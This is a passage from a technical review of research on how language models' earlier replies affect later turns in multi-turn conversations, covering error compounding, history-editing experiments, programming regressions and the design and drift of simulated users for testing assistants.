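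Self-conditioning probably isn't the main cause of the late decline. Serval repeated the analysis using only steps whose history contained no mistakes of any kind. The error rate for duplicates still rose, from 3 in 2,682 steps to 5 in 385, and a second machine gave similar figures. These counts are small, and Serval chose this check after seeing the data, but the result suggests that a late decline can happen without earlier mistakes to cause it.

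The counter had looked robust for about 100 steps when Serval added 10 to the count in one of the model's own replies. In all 20 runs, the count was still exactly 10 too high 16 to 20 steps later. The model kept adding 1 correctly, so it carried the inserted error forward without making new ones. When every message began with a reminder of the correct count, the model returned to it within two steps.

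A block of irrelevant text before each record was also enough to make the count go wrong in all 20 runs, while errors in copying and adding did not clearly increase. Sinha and colleagues found their running sum fragile, whereas Serval found the counter stable, but adding 1 is much easier than looking up a number and adding it. The counter was also less reliable in some other Qwen3 models. Without irrelevant text, the count went wrong in 14 of 20 runs with the 4-billion-parameter model, 2 of 20 with the 32-billion model and none with the 14-billion model. Serval tested only one family of models on one artificial task, so these differences may not carry over to other models or tasks.

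### Newer tests of a model's own history

Results from other tasks are mixed. *Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models* (2026) compared nine models on 36-turn radio exchanges. The history contained either the model's own earlier messages or the real ones. With short, simple prompts, the two conditions were indistinguishable. With one overloaded prompt, messages written from the model's own history drifted away from the real ones within ten turns and did not recover, while those written from the real history showed no such drift.

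Seeing the correct history also led the models to invent more facts. Real controllers mention wind and air pressure, and after seeing such messages the models did the same but made up the values. A score for freedom from invented facts fell from 2.9 to 2.4. So an error-free history can still cause errors when the model imitates a kind of statement without having the information needed to make it correctly.

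In *The Cost of Conversation* (2026), models answered questions about videos as they received new clues over several turns. When a clue contradicted their previous answer, 14 open models repeated that answer 29% to 65% of the time. Four newer and stronger commercial models, including GPT-5.4 and Grok-4.3, did so less often, 15% to 29% of the time. *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) tests which earlier replies most affect the final answer by replacing one reply at a time with neutral text and scoring the final answer again.

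### Does predicting likely text mean predicting mistakes?

Sinha and colleagues suggest that self-conditioning follows from next-token training. A model that learns to continue text plausibly will continue a page of wrong sums with another wrong sum, much as it picks up a task from correct examples in a prompt. This explanation fits their finding that increasing model size doesn't reduce the effect, since larger models are better at predicting what comes next. It also fits the results for models trained with reinforcement learning, although removing those models' earlier reasoning from the context may also have contributed.

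The same principle could explain why a model recovers after a scrambled passage. Most training text is fluent, so fluent text may still be the best prediction after one such passage. A hundred turns of wrong totals, however, are much stronger evidence that the next total will be wrong too.

Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, measured the probabilities directly in six small models, with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters. Each model received a failed request to a software tool and the resulting error message, then had to act again. The odds of each token in the failed request rose by a factor of 2.8 on average, although the error message should have lowered them. Among four candidate actions, the probability of repeating the failed one rose from 6% to 54%.

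Gumaan then separated the effect of the wording from the effect of the error message:

change in ln π(failed request) = effect of having the request in the context + effect of learning that it failed.

Gumaan measured the first term by replacing the error message with a neutral acknowledgment. This term accounted for 83% of the change. The second term was small, and its direction depended on the task. In program repair, for instance, the error message made the faulty code slightly less likely, but far too little to cancel the effect of the code itself.

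This is good evidence that small models copy what is in front of them, but copying is narrower than a general tendency to predict mistakes. A repeated request reuses the same string, while each turn of the running sum needs a new number. In Serval's counter, the model kept adding 1 after a mistake instead of making more mistakes, which is evidence against the general tendency, at least for a single mistake in an easy task. The remaining possibility is that many wrong totals lead the model to infer a wrong rule, or no clear rule. The edited histories don't distinguish this from imitation of an error-prone writer.

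Copying explains why some obvious remedies fail. Telling the models not to repeat the failed request didn't reduce repetition in Gumaan's tests, and in *The Cost of Conversation* an instruction to ignore earlier answers lowered one model's accuracy from 58.0% to 54.7%. In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) trained models to recognize and correct artificial mistakes in worked solutions. Accuracy barely improved, and even when a model flagged its own mistake, it often repeated it. They attribute much of the failure to differences between artificial mistakes and the ones models actually make. Those differences are also a reason for caution about experiments that plant artificial errors in a history.

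Deleting the mistake helps in some settings and makes things worse in others. In the video task, removing the model's earlier replies helped about as much as having the user point out that they were wrong. In Gumaan's tests, removing the failed request made exact repeats 2.6 times as common, because the deletion returned the model to the context that had produced the request. Replacing the request with a short description of what went wrong removed 76% of the unwanted rise in log-probability.

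Deleting an error from the transcript also doesn't undo the action. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026) points out that the earlier experiments on self-conditioning edited histories that weren't connected to an environment. If an airline assistant has booked the wrong flight, deleting that turn leaves the booking in place and removes the assistant's only record of it.

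## How earlier replies affect later ones in a conversation

An assistant's reply in an ordinary conversation is harder to judge than a running total because it may rest on a wrong guess about what the user wants and still contain half of the program the user needs. Deleting the reply removes the useful code along with the wrong guess. Researchers have compared tasks given in one message with the same tasks spread over a conversation. They have also edited the assistant's replies in these conversations to measure how much of the difference in results those replies cause.

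### The same task at once or in pieces

*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) took 600 instructions from existing tests and split each into pieces. In one instruction, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the question is how long he needs to have 60. In the split version, the user first asks only how long it will be before Jay is ready for a snowball fight, then reveals one fact per turn. GPT-4o-mini played the user and chose which piece to reveal next. The assistant got no warning that the first message was incomplete.

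The tasks were to write Python functions, database queries and function calls (commands to other software), solve arithmetic problems, describe tables and summarize documents. Fifteen models attempted each instruction ten times in each version. Their scores in the gradual version were on average 39% lower in relative terms. GPT-4.1's score, for example, fell from 93 to 46 points out of 100 on database queries and from 97 to 73 on Python functions.

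The researchers also gave the models all the pieces in a single message, as a bulleted list. The models then scored 95% as high as they did with the original instruction, so the rewording explains little of the drop.

Most models could still solve the tasks in a good run. For each instruction, Laban and colleagues compared a model's 90th- and 10th-percentile scores over ten runs. The 90th percentile was only 16% lower in the gradual version, but the gap between the two more than doubled, to about 50 points. Setting the temperature to zero, which makes a model choose the most probable token each time, still left a gap of around 30 points in the two models tested.

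In a smaller experiment with 31 instructions and two models, quality dropped as soon as an instruction was split over two turns, and splitting it into as many as eight pieces made little further difference. If each extra turn added its own risk of an unrepaired error, eight pieces should lower quality clearly more than two. The 39% drop is therefore weak evidence that errors compound from turn to turn. Quality also didn't drop in a translation task where each turn added two sentences, probably because a model can translate each sentence almost independently of the others.

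### Several causes in one gap

A model told that Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour and needs 60 may answer "3 hours". When the user then says how fast the snowballs melt, the right answer becomes 5 hours. If the model still gets it wrong, it may be influenced by the answer it gave before it had all the facts, which is still in the context. It may also have trouble combining facts from five separate messages, which could happen even if its earlier replies did no harm. Missing information can explain a wrong answer in the middle of the conversation, but not at the last turn, when the user has revealed everything.

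Laban and colleagues found that, in Python and arithmetic tasks, conversations scored 31 on average when the assistant first offered a complete answer in the first fifth of the turns, and 64 when it first did so in the last fifth. The study's design may explain part of this difference. Each conversation ended as soon as an answer was correct, so a correct first answer always came at the end. The assistant's answers also grew longer as it revised them, and even the correct Python programs were 27% longer than those written from a complete instruction, which suggests that parts of earlier attempts stayed in.

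Another of their experiments separates the causes better. After a gradual conversation, the user restated all the pieces in one final message.

| Average over four tasks | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| All pieces in one message, no conversation before it | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| Gradual conversation, then all pieces in one message | 66.5 | 76.6 |
| Gradual conversation only | 50.4 | 59.1 |

In the first two rows, the model receives the same information in the same form, so the conversation before the final message lowered GPT-4o's score by about 14 points. Restating the pieces raised its score by about 17 points, which suggests that scattering information lowers scores on its own, although the extra message also gave the model one more attempt.

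Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, blame the gap on the assistant misreading what the user wants. They write the probability of a reply R, given the conversation C, as

P(R | C) = Σ P(R | I) × P(I | C),

where the sum runs over every intent I that the user might have. P(R | I) describes how well the model carries out a known request, and P(I | C) how well it works out which request the user has in mind. They argue that only the second ability fails. Given a fragment, a model assumes what an average user would want, and a larger model makes the same assumption with more confidence.

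One remedy is to have a second model, the mediator, read the conversation and rewrite it as one complete request. On four tasks, GPT-5.2 averaged 91% when it received complete instructions at once, 48.5% when it received them gradually over a conversation, and 72.6% when the mediator rewrote that conversation. Two other models gained 20 and 21 points with the mediator.

This experiment can't separate misread intent from reliance on earlier replies, because the assistant receives only the mediator's rewritten request, without its own earlier replies. One of the mediator's guidelines is to ignore those replies. The pieces of the request in this test are sufficient together, as the scores for the bulleted list show. The test therefore doesn't support Liu and colleagues' argument that users leave out information no model could recover, though that may be true of real users. They have better evidence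 against simple forgetting, since a memory tool that retrieved facts from earlier turns raised GPT-4o-mini's score only from 53.6% to 56.5%.

### Replacing every earlier reply

A more direct test changes only the assistant's side of the conversation. *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, from September 2026, runs this test on the same six kinds of task, with 627 instructions and five models. On a scale from 0 to 1, the gap in scores between complete and gradual instructions was 0.137 for GPT-5.6 Luna, 0.164 for Grok 4.5, 0.193 for GPT-4o, 0.211 for DeepSeek V3.2 and 0.224 for Qwen3-14B. Grok 4.5 scored highest with complete instructions but didn't have the smallest gap.

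The researchers then replaced every assistant reply except the last with "Acknowledged" in 2,973 finished gradual conversations. The same model generated a new last reply with all of the user's original messages still in its context.

| | Change in score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All models and tasks | +0.027 | +0.013 to +0.041 |
| Function calls | +0.223 | +0.181 to +0.265 |
| Database queries | +0.036 | −0.007 to +0.080 |
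| Python functions | −0.133 | −0.180 to −0.087 |
| DeepSeek V3.2, all tasks | −0.149 | −0.186 to −0.111 |

The average gap across the five models was about 0.19, and removing the assistant's earlier replies closed only about a seventh of it. But this small average combines large effects in opposite directions. Among the 1,924 conversations with a right-or-wrong outcome, removing the replies turned 303 of 595 failures (50.9%) into successes and 195 of 1,329 successes (14.7%) into failures, a net gain of 108 successes, or 5.6 percentage points.

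Function calls improved in all five models, while Python functions got worse in four, plausibly because an earlier reply in a programming task often contains a partly working program, which the model has to write again from scratch once the reply is gone. The model has also probably never been trained on a conversation in which the assistant says only "Acknowledged" for six turns, and if it copies that pattern, its final answer may be too short. Some of the harm could come from the replacement text rather than the loss of useful work.

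Replacing the replies also shortens the conversation, which might help by itself. To check this, the researchers chose 300 conversations in advance, ten for each combination of model and task, and repeated "Acknowledged" until each replacement had as many words as the original reply. In the 264 usable conversations, the score rose by 0.069 with short replacements and by 0.068 with long ones. Length in words therefore doesn't explain the benefit. However, the long replacements match the original replies less exactly in tokens, and a page of one repeated word may be easier to ignore than a page of ordinary text.

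A model may also give a different answer the second time even if the history hasn't changed. Some failures will then become successes by luck, and some successes will become failures, so both percentages above may be too high. The researchers also regenerated the last reply from the unedited history in 40 of Qwen3-14B's conversations. Short replacements scored 0.358 higher than this plain rerun, so luck doesn't explain the whole benefit. But the researchers had selected these conversations because the model had done worse in them than with complete instructions, so the figure is weak evidence about conversations in general.

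### Changing one reply at a time

To find out which replies matter, the same researchers replaced a single reply with "Acknowledged", kept everything before it, and had the model rewrite its later replies. They left the user's later messages as recorded, so the experiment doesn't capture how a reply affects the conversation by changing what the user says next.

They used only conversations in which the model did worse than when it received the complete instruction in a single message. On right-or-wrong tasks, this meant the model succeeded with the single message and failed in the conversation. On other tasks, it meant the model scored at least 0.10 lower in the conversation. They selected 237 of 977 such conversations, with at most eight for each model and task, and made 1,440 usable edits, one at a time.

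At least one edit improved the result in 63.7% of the conversations. Among conversations with right-or-wrong tasks, 48.4% had at least one edit that turned failure into success. But averaged over conversations, 57.6% of edits changed nothing, while 31.5% helped and 10.8% made the result worse. Replies near the end mattered about as much as earlier ones.

The selection inflates these numbers. Every selected conversation with a right-or-wrong task had scored 0, so a rerun could only match or improve that score. Each conversation also got about six tries. If a rerun without edits had a 10% chance of success, six independent tries would produce at least one success in 47% of conversations, even if the edits had no effect.

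Measuring an edit's effect requires an unedited rerun, which keeps the original reply and regenerates everything after it. In the 40 Qwen3-14B conversations, edits scored 0.085 higher on average than these reruns, with a 95% interval from 0.027 to 0.154. Of 219 edits, 57 did better than the rerun, 35 did worse and 127 did the same. So single replies do affect the outcome, but the benefit of editing them is modest.

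### Removing replies from real chats

Few real conversations consist of a single instruction split across several messages. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026) used recorded chats between people and AI models on subjects such as coding, science and creative writing. Four models answered the user's next message given different parts of the conversation history, and GPT-5 judged these answers against ones written with the full history.

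Replacing the earlier replies with one-sentence summaries, or keeping only the latest exchange, often worked as well as keeping the full text, or better. Removing all of the assistant's replies but keeping the user's messages lowered quality modestly, while removing the whole history lowered it substantially. Cutting the replies had a limited effect partly because 36.4% of the later user messages were complete requests that needed no history.

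In the main experiment, the models continued conversations whose recorded replies came mostly from other models, so the experiment doesn't directly test the effect of a model's own words. When Huang and colleagues gave each model its own replies instead, the models often did about as well without those replies as with them. In the gradual arithmetic task, removing the replies recovered part of the lost accuracy.

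Huang and colleagues also looked for *context pollution*, meaning errors or habits that carry over from earlier replies to later ones. In one chat, the user asked for code that used a method called UMAP and later asked to switch to another, t-SNE. The model kept a setting from the UMAP code, which caused a bug. An AI judge found pollution in 14% of GPT-5.2's replies and in 39% of conversations.

They then replaced the earlier replies with unrelated text of the same length, and the error disappeared in all 96 cases they retested. This shows that the errors came from the earlier replies. It doesn't show that quality improved, because once a reply is removed, the judge can't find anything carried over from it, whether or not the new answer is better.

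### Contextual inertia

In *Breaking Contextual Inertia*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call a model's tendency to stick to its earlier reasoning after the user adds or corrects something *contextual inertia*. They tested instructions given gradually and conversations in which the user starts with wrong facts and then corrects them. For example, an airline customer might first ask for the cheapest flight and then explain that arriving by noon matters more. An assistant with contextual inertia would keep adjusting its list of cheap flights.

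Chen and colleagues used GPT-4o to rate how closely each final answer followed the reply before it. The similarity was about equally high in conversations that ended well and in those that ended badly. They conclude that the models follow earlier reasoning whether or not it is sound. However, some similarity is expected, since a good answer to a nearly solved problem should look much like the previous one.

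GPT-4o also assigned a cause to each failure. It attributed 70% to 90% of failures to earlier replies, a broad category that includes correct but misleading ones, and the rest to new mistakes in the last turn. Nobody tested these judgments by removing the suspected reply to see whether the failure went away. In the replacement experiment above, the researchers removed all the earlier replies, and about half of the failures became successes, some of them probably by luck. The models also differed. Chen and colleagues used small open models with 3 to 7 billion parameters, and only instructions that these models usually solved when they got everything at once.

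Their remedy uses this single-message ability to train the model. They collect conversations in which the model does worse than with the complete instruction, let it write several final replies to each, and reward the better ones. A correct reply earns 1 point. Each reply also earns a smaller bonus that depends on

(p₁ × p₂ × … × p_L)^(1/L),

where L is the number of tokens in the reply and each p is the probability that the original, untrained model would give to that token after reading the complete instruction in one message. For a three-token reply with probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, the value is the cube root of 0.36, or 0.71. The bonus favors replies that the model might have written if the conversation had never happened.

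| Accuracy | Before training | Reward for correct answers only | With the bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, gradual arithmetic | 49% | 64% | 72% |
| Qwen3-4B, gradual arithmetic | 77% | 84% | 90% |
| Qwen3-4B, gradual Python tasks | 37% | 47% | 55% |

The training data contained only arithmetic, so the gain in Python is a good sign that the models learned something general about conversations. Rewarding correct answers produced about half or more of each gain. The bonus usually increased the gain, though Qwen2.5-7B did slightly better without the bonus in one test of corrected facts. After training, final answers still followed earlier replies closely in conversations where the original model had succeeded, but less closely where it had failed, which is better than if the model had simply learned to disregard its earlier replies.

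### Programs that lose working behavior

In a programming conversation, the user wants the code from earlier replies to keep working as later replies change it. In *Regression Accumulation in Multi-Turn LLM Programming Conversations*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured how well six models kept it working. Each conversation began with one of 542 small Python tasks and continued with seven requests for changes, such as checking inputs, storing results for reuse or turning the function into a class. After every turn, the researchers reran the original tests. A test that fails after having passed before is a *regression*.

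| Share of original tests passed | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 7 | Turn 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 90% | 80% | 76% | 75% | 72% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 88% | 81% | 80% | 78% | 76% |
| Qwen3-32B | 73% | 63% | 50% | 60% | 58% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 76% | 63% | 50% | 48% | 32% |

All six models ended below their starting point, and some behavior that had worked broke in between 40% and 73% of the tasks. The decline was uneven. Most of GPT-4o's loss came in the second and third turns, and almost nothing changed over the next four. The requests in those two turns were for input checks and support for more input types, while Llama's late drop followed a request to make the algorithm faster. Since every conversation had the same requests in the same order, the timing may reflect the difficulty of each request rather than the number of turns.

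A program that is broken at one turn can work again a few turns later. Ma and colleagues report that Qwen3-32B rose from 50% at turn 3 to 67% at turn 6, and that a reasoning model, DS-R1-Distill-32B, rose from 25% to 57% over the same turns. These figures are more encouraging than their conclusion that no model showed sustained recovery.

Four of the researchers examined 384 failures by hand. In 56% of them, new code conflicted with old requirements, most often because a new input check rejected something the original task allowed. The model had forgotten an earlier requirement in only 21%. Reminders should therefore help little, and a test of two remedies supports this. The first remedy listed the earlier requirements at the start of every request. The second ran the original tests after each turn and, if fewer passed than before, gave the model the last passing program and one more try.

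| Points lost between turn 1 and turn 8 | DeepSeek-V3 | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 11.8 | 44.5 |
| Reminder of earlier requirements | 11.1 | 40.3 |
| Return to the last passing program | 3.2 | 28.8 |
| Both | 3.5 | 33.8 |

DeepSeek-V3's final score was 4.3 points higher with the reminder, but 3.6 of those points were already present at turn 1, before the first reminder. Returning to a passing program clearly helped, though the comparison favors this method because the same tests triggered retries and determined the score. In ordinary work, a developer's tests cover only part of what the program should do.

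These results don't show how much of the loss came from the models' own earlier code. To measure that, the researchers would have needed to give the models a correct program at each turn and make the same request.

### When to trim, restart or repair

Laban and colleagues advise users to start a new conversation when the current one is going badly, and to put all their requirements into the first message. The user can ask the assistant to collect those requirements first. Their results support this advice for tasks where the user's messages contain everything needed. A single message with all the pieces scored nearly as well as the original instruction, while restating the pieces inside the old conversation scored much lower. A restart also gives the model a fresh attempt, which helps a lot when good and bad runs are 50 points apart, provided the user can recognize a good result.

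The user should read the assistant's summary of the requirements before using it, because it may carry any misunderstanding into the new conversation. Liu and colleagues' mediator makes such a summary automatically, and GPT-5.2 still scored 18 points lower with the mediator than with complete instructions.

Restarting a conversation or trimming its history does harm when later turns depend on work in the earlier replies. A request to "fix the second reference" makes no sense without the list of references. In programming, the last version that passed its tests is worth keeping even if later versions and the discussion around them are not. A new conversation also needs a record of any action already taken, such as a changed booking.

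It is hard to tell in advance which replies to drop. The single-reply edits showed that a reply's position in the conversation is a poor guide. Huang and colleagues trained a small classifier to decide at each turn whether GPT-5.2 needed the assistant's earlier replies. With the classifier, GPT-5.2 kept over 99% of its full-history performance but still used 87% of the tokens, so a cautious filter saves few of them.

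In *Where Did We Go Wrong?* (Morosini, Sun and Perakis, 2026), the assistant keeps a list of what it has understood and repairs only the doubtful entries. Suppose the customer wants to leave after 6 p.m., but the assistant has noted "before 6 p.m." and offers a 2 p.m. flight, which the customer turns down. The assistant can't tell from the refusal alone which entry is wrong, so it estimates how likely each of the other flights is to be the one the customer wants. The chance that an entry is wrong is the total probability of the flights it rules out. If evening flights have a total probability of 0.8, the entry "before 6 p.m." has a 0.8 chance of being wrong. The assistant deletes an entry when this chance is high, asks the customer when it is moderate, and otherwise carries on.

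In free-form conversations on four subjects, this approach needed 46% to 79% fewer additional turns to recover from a first failure than the best alternative. It requires a list of everything the user might want, which an airline has for its flights but a writing assistant doesn't have for an essay. It also assumes that answers to checking questions are always reliable. When both conditions hold, one question about the departure time can save the customer from explaining the whole trip again.

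## Simulated users trained on human conversations

Developers often test an assistant by having another model, called a *user simulator*, play the user, because tests with real users are slow and expensive. Some developers instruct a general chat model to act like a user. Others train a model on the human side of recorded conversations, which is behavior cloning of the user instead of the assistant. The state is the transcript up to the assistant's latest reply, usually with a short description of what the user wants. The action is the user's next message, and the experts are the people who wrote the recorded user messages.

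Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, trained a simulator this way on WildChat, a public collection of people's conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They then trained small assistants with different simulators and asked 283 people to compare the results. The assistant trained with the WildChat simulator beat the original assistant 58% of the time, while the one trained with a chat model instructed to play the user won 51% of the time, no better than chance.

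### Two sources of shift

The simulator is trained on histories in which people wrote all the earlier user messages, but in use it responds to histories containing its own. The assistant may also differ from the one in the recordings, since developers usually want to test a new one. Suppose the airline trains a simulated customer on transcripts from its old assistant, which asked for one detail at a time, and uses it to test a new assistant that asks for everything at once.

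| | Old assistant | New assistant |
|---|---|---|
| **Human wrote the earlier user messages** | Training | Shift from the assistant only |
| **Simulator wrote the earlier user messages** | Shift from the simulator only | Normal use |

The shift caused by the simulator's own messages is feedback-driven, so it is absent before the first message and can grow with every turn. The shift caused by a new assistant can appear in full at that assistant's first reply, even if the simulator has so far written exactly what a person would. A developer can isolate the simulator's contribution by running it with the old assistant.

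Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL*, make a similar division for the training of assistants, and they bound the error that an unrealistic simulator causes. Let δₜ be the average distance between the real user's and the simulator's probabilities for the next message at turn t, measured in conversations with real users. If each turn scores between −R and R, the assistant's expected total with the simulator differs from its total with real users by at most

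R × (T·δ₁ + (T − 1)·δ₂ + … + 1·δ_T).

The multipliers are the same as in Ross and Bagnell's proof, so with a constant δ the bound grows quadratically. But the training method Wang and colleagues propose scores only the assistant's final reply, so the same argument gives a bound that grows only linearly.

Neither shift shows up in the usual test on held-out transcripts. In *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues* (Scarlatos, Lee and colleagues, 2026), models wrote a student's next message in a math tutoring chat, always given the real conversation so far. They did worst in the early turns, when they had little context. This shows that more context helps, but not whether a simulated student becomes less realistic over a conversation that includes its own earlier messages.

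### Labels that depend on the future

Testers often want to simulate a particular kind of user, such as one who gets frustrated. A common method is to have a model label each finished conversation, then train the simulator to write each user message given the label and the conversation so far. Tennenholtz, Meshi and colleagues (2026) show in *Controllable User Simulation* that such a label also carries information about what the recorded assistant did later in the conversation.

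In one example, customers buy one item 80% of the time when the assistant recommends it, and another item 20% of the time. The recorded assistant recommended each equally often, so half the customers bought something. A simulator trained on the labels "bought" and "left" learns to act out whichever label it is given. If a tester assigns labels in the recorded proportions, half the simulated customers will buy, even from a new assistant that always recommends the better-selling item and would sell to 80% of real customers.

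The right message for a given label and history changes with the assistant, so a simulator that matched the recorded users perfectly would still fail. This problem is therefore not covariate shift in the strict sense, although Tennenholtz and colleagues describe it as arising under covariate shift.

They also prove that one consequence can grow geometrically. For each user message, let ρ be its probability among real users with that label who talk to the new assistant, divided by its probability under the simulator. The product of ρ over all turns, W, is the weight that a simulated conversation would need to count correctly. Its average is 1. If ρ has a variance of at least η at every turn, each turn multiplies the average of W² by at least 1 + η, so

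variance of W ≥ (1 + η)^T − 1.

Suppose half of all users make request A and half make request B. With the recorded assistant, all A requests and half of B requests succeed. With a stricter new assistant, half of A requests and a tenth of B requests succeed. A's share of successful conversations is therefore two thirds in the recordings and five sixths with the new assistant, so ρ is 1.25 for A and 0.5 for B, with a variance of 0.125. If ρ had this variance at every turn, the variance of W would be 0.8 after five turns and 9.5 after twenty.

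The theorem concerns this variance, not the average error, which may grow more slowly. The growth must also stop once the conversation has determined the label, because later messages add no information about it.

### Aware and unaware simulators

Tennenholtz and colleagues tested two remedies. The first replaces the fixed label with a short note on the user's current mood and intentions, which the simulator writes before each message, based only on the conversation so far. The second adds the assistant's instructions to the simulator's input.

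The simulators were trained on conversations between people and nine shopping assistants with different styles, then tested with four assistants that were not in the training data. People had also talked to those four, which gave a human baseline. The table shows how the simulators behaved with a very terse assistant. It also shows the variance in how many words the simulated user wrote per conversation, divided by the variance for people, for all four assistants together.

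| | Words per message, terse assistant | Conversations with negative sentiment, terse assistant | Variance ratio, 2 turns | Variance ratio, 5 turns | Average growth per turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 11.7 | 11.9% | 1 | 1 | – |
| Fixed label, unaware | 25.4 | 26.8% | 1.76 | 4.89 | 42% |
| Fixed label, aware | 13.2 | 16.4% | 1.28 | 1.81 | 14% |
| Running state, unaware | 14.1 | 18.2% | 1.14 | 1.35 | 6% |
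| Running state, aware | 11.8 | 12.2% | 1.03 | 1.02 | 1% |

The ordering is clear, but the growth rates are rough. At five turns, the ratio of 4.89 has a 95% interval of 1.25 to 8.30, and the ratio of 1.02 has one of 0.59 to 1.90. Part of the extra variance also comes from opposite errors with different assistants, which can occur without errors accumulating. The standard simulator wrote 92 words per conversation with the terse assistant and 28 with a long-winded one, while people wrote about 40 with each.

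The researchers also estimated the variance of W itself. For the standard simulator, it nearly tripled with each turn, from 0.24 at two turns to 5.14 at five. At five turns, 1,000 simulated conversations carry about as much information as 160 correctly distributed ones. For the aware simulator with a running state, the variance rose by 0.01 per turn, from 0.02 to 0.05. This comparison somewhat favors the running state, because the researchers calculated W relative to that state instead of a fixed label.

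With the terse assistant, 8.9% of the standard simulator's conversations and 5.2% of people's contained negative emotion by the first turn. By the fifth, the figures were 25.9% and 11.9%. The gap widened because the counts are cumulative. The simulator added about four percentage points more than people did in each of the first two turns but only about one more in the fifth, so the gap did not grow faster as the conversations went on.

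A fixed label can also hide differences between assistants. When simulated users were labeled as ending up frustrated, 75% to 78% of them became frustrated with each of the four assistants. When the researchers instead specified users with little patience, 39% became frustrated with a dry, long-winded assistant and 10% with a sympathetic one.

### Users who wander off

In *Towards User Simulators That Stay on Task and Still Sound Natural*, Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026) split each user's goal into separate pieces of information and checked which pieces appeared in each message. Across five fine-tuned simulators, 18.6% to 50.5% of messages contained none of these pieces, compared with 6.9% of human messages. The figure for Suh and colleagues' simulator was 31.8%. Messages that only repeated earlier information were a separate category and made up a third of human messages.

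These percentages pool all turns, so they don't show whether simulators drift more as a conversation goes on, but results for longer tasks suggest they might. The researchers called a conversation valid if it covered at least 80% of the goal, ended properly, passed basic quality checks and was classed as human by at least one of three detectors of artificial text. With one piece of information to convey, 56% of the conversations from Suh and colleagues' simulator were valid, but with seven pieces only 1% were. For people, the figures were 88% and 82%. More pieces usually mean more turns, but they also give a simulator more to leave out, even if it doesn't drift.

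Gul and colleagues then trained their own fine-tuned simulator further in whole conversations with an assistant. They rewarded it for covering the goal, ending at the right time and fooling a detector that they retrained every 25 steps. The resulting model, UserLM-2.0, reduced the share of off-task messages from 18.6% to 4.3%. But with seven pieces of information, only 13% of its conversations were valid. They used the same assistant in training and testing, so the results don't show how UserLM-2.0 performs with a new one.

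Instructed chat models have a different weakness. Two that the researchers examined revealed 70% to 77% of the user's goal in their first message, while people revealed 56%. An assistant tested with such a simulated user gets an unusually easy start and little new information later.

### Supervised and whole-conversation training

Chen, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *TRACER*, compared the two kinds of training on customer-service chats in which the business wants users to leave contact details. They first trained a simulator on the recorded messages. Then they had it hold whole conversations with a fixed assistant and rewarded it when the simulated user's interest in the offer rose and fell much as the real user's had and ended at the same level.

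Judges saw a real and a simulated conversation for the same user profile and had to identify the real one. They were right 61.8% of the time when the simulator had only supervised training and 49.5% after its additional training, where guessing gives 50%. The share of simulated users who left their details rose from 12% to 50%, close to the 51% of real users who did.

Most of the gain in behavior came without practice on the simulator's own conversations. In a version trained with reinforcement learning, but not the multi-turn kind, 53% of users left their details. This version predicted the individual user's decision correctly in 74% of cases, compared with 58% after supervised training and 79% for the full method. The judges didn't assess it, so we don't know how much whole-conversation practice contributed to fooling them.

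### Probing for persona drift

A simulated user may also lose track of who it is supposed to be. To measure this *persona drift*, Luo and Laban (2026), in *SPASM*, asked the simulator the same questions about its concerns, emotions and motivation before the conversation and again at later turns. They converted each answer into a vector that represents its meaning and defined

drift at turn t = 1 − cosine similarity of the answer at turn t and the first answer.

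Drift is 0 if the two vectors point in the same direction. Drift grew gradually during conversations of up to 20 messages between two copies of GPT-4o-mini. The simulators were instructed chat models, not models trained on human conversations, but the same probe can be applied to either.

Much of the problem came from how the software presented the conversation history. When Luo and Laban relabeled every earlier message as the speaker's own or the partner's, drift fell on most measures, though the concern and emotion measures improved more consistently than motivation. Human checkers found that a speaker had slipped into its partner's role in 9% to 82% of conversations with the ordinary format, depending on the pair of models, and in none with the new labels. The models and their instructions were the same in both formats, so long conversations do not inevitably cause these role mix-ups.

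The probe has no human baseline. A worried customer who gets a good answer should be less worried afterwards, but the measure also counts that change as drift. The probe questions and answers also have to stay out of the conversation, or they would reinforce the simulator's persona.

### Whose decline is it?

When an assistant scores lower late in a simulated conversation, the simulated user may be the cause. *UserProxyBench* (2026) kept the same GPT-5.5 assistant and changed only the simulated user, and the average score ranged from 0.644 to 0.796. The assistant's success rate was about 52 percentage points lower in conversations where the user strayed from its goal. Suppose straying caused that whole gap, and users strayed in 2% of short conversations and 12% of long ones. The success rate would then be about five points lower in the long conversations, even if the assistant performed no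 worse in them.

Other tests found smaller effects. In *Lost in Simulation* (2026), switching the user model changed the success rate by up to about nine percentage points. In *AppWorld-UL* (2026), the standard deviation across user models was about two points, and reviewers judged 4 of 312 simulated replies wrong. How much the simulator matters therefore depends on the task.

Existing tools for checking simulators may fail to detect a biased one. In an experiment described in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026), researchers made a simulated user give one assistant more favorable feedback. This changed the assistants' scores and ranking, but none of four evaluation suites for simulators detected the bias.

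The most direct check is to have people do the same tasks with the same assistant. If average quality falls from early to late turns only with simulated users, the assistant alone can't explain the drop. Scoring the simulated user's messages at each turn can then show whether the simulator drifted from human behavior before the assistant's quality fell.

A simulator can also hide a real decline in quality. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people on the same 165 tasks and found that the simulators were more cooperative and objected less often when something went wrong. A simulated customer who asked for a Sunday ticket may thank the assistant for a Saturday one, and a test that relies on the customer's reaction will count the conversation as a success.

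## How to compare early and late parts of a conversation

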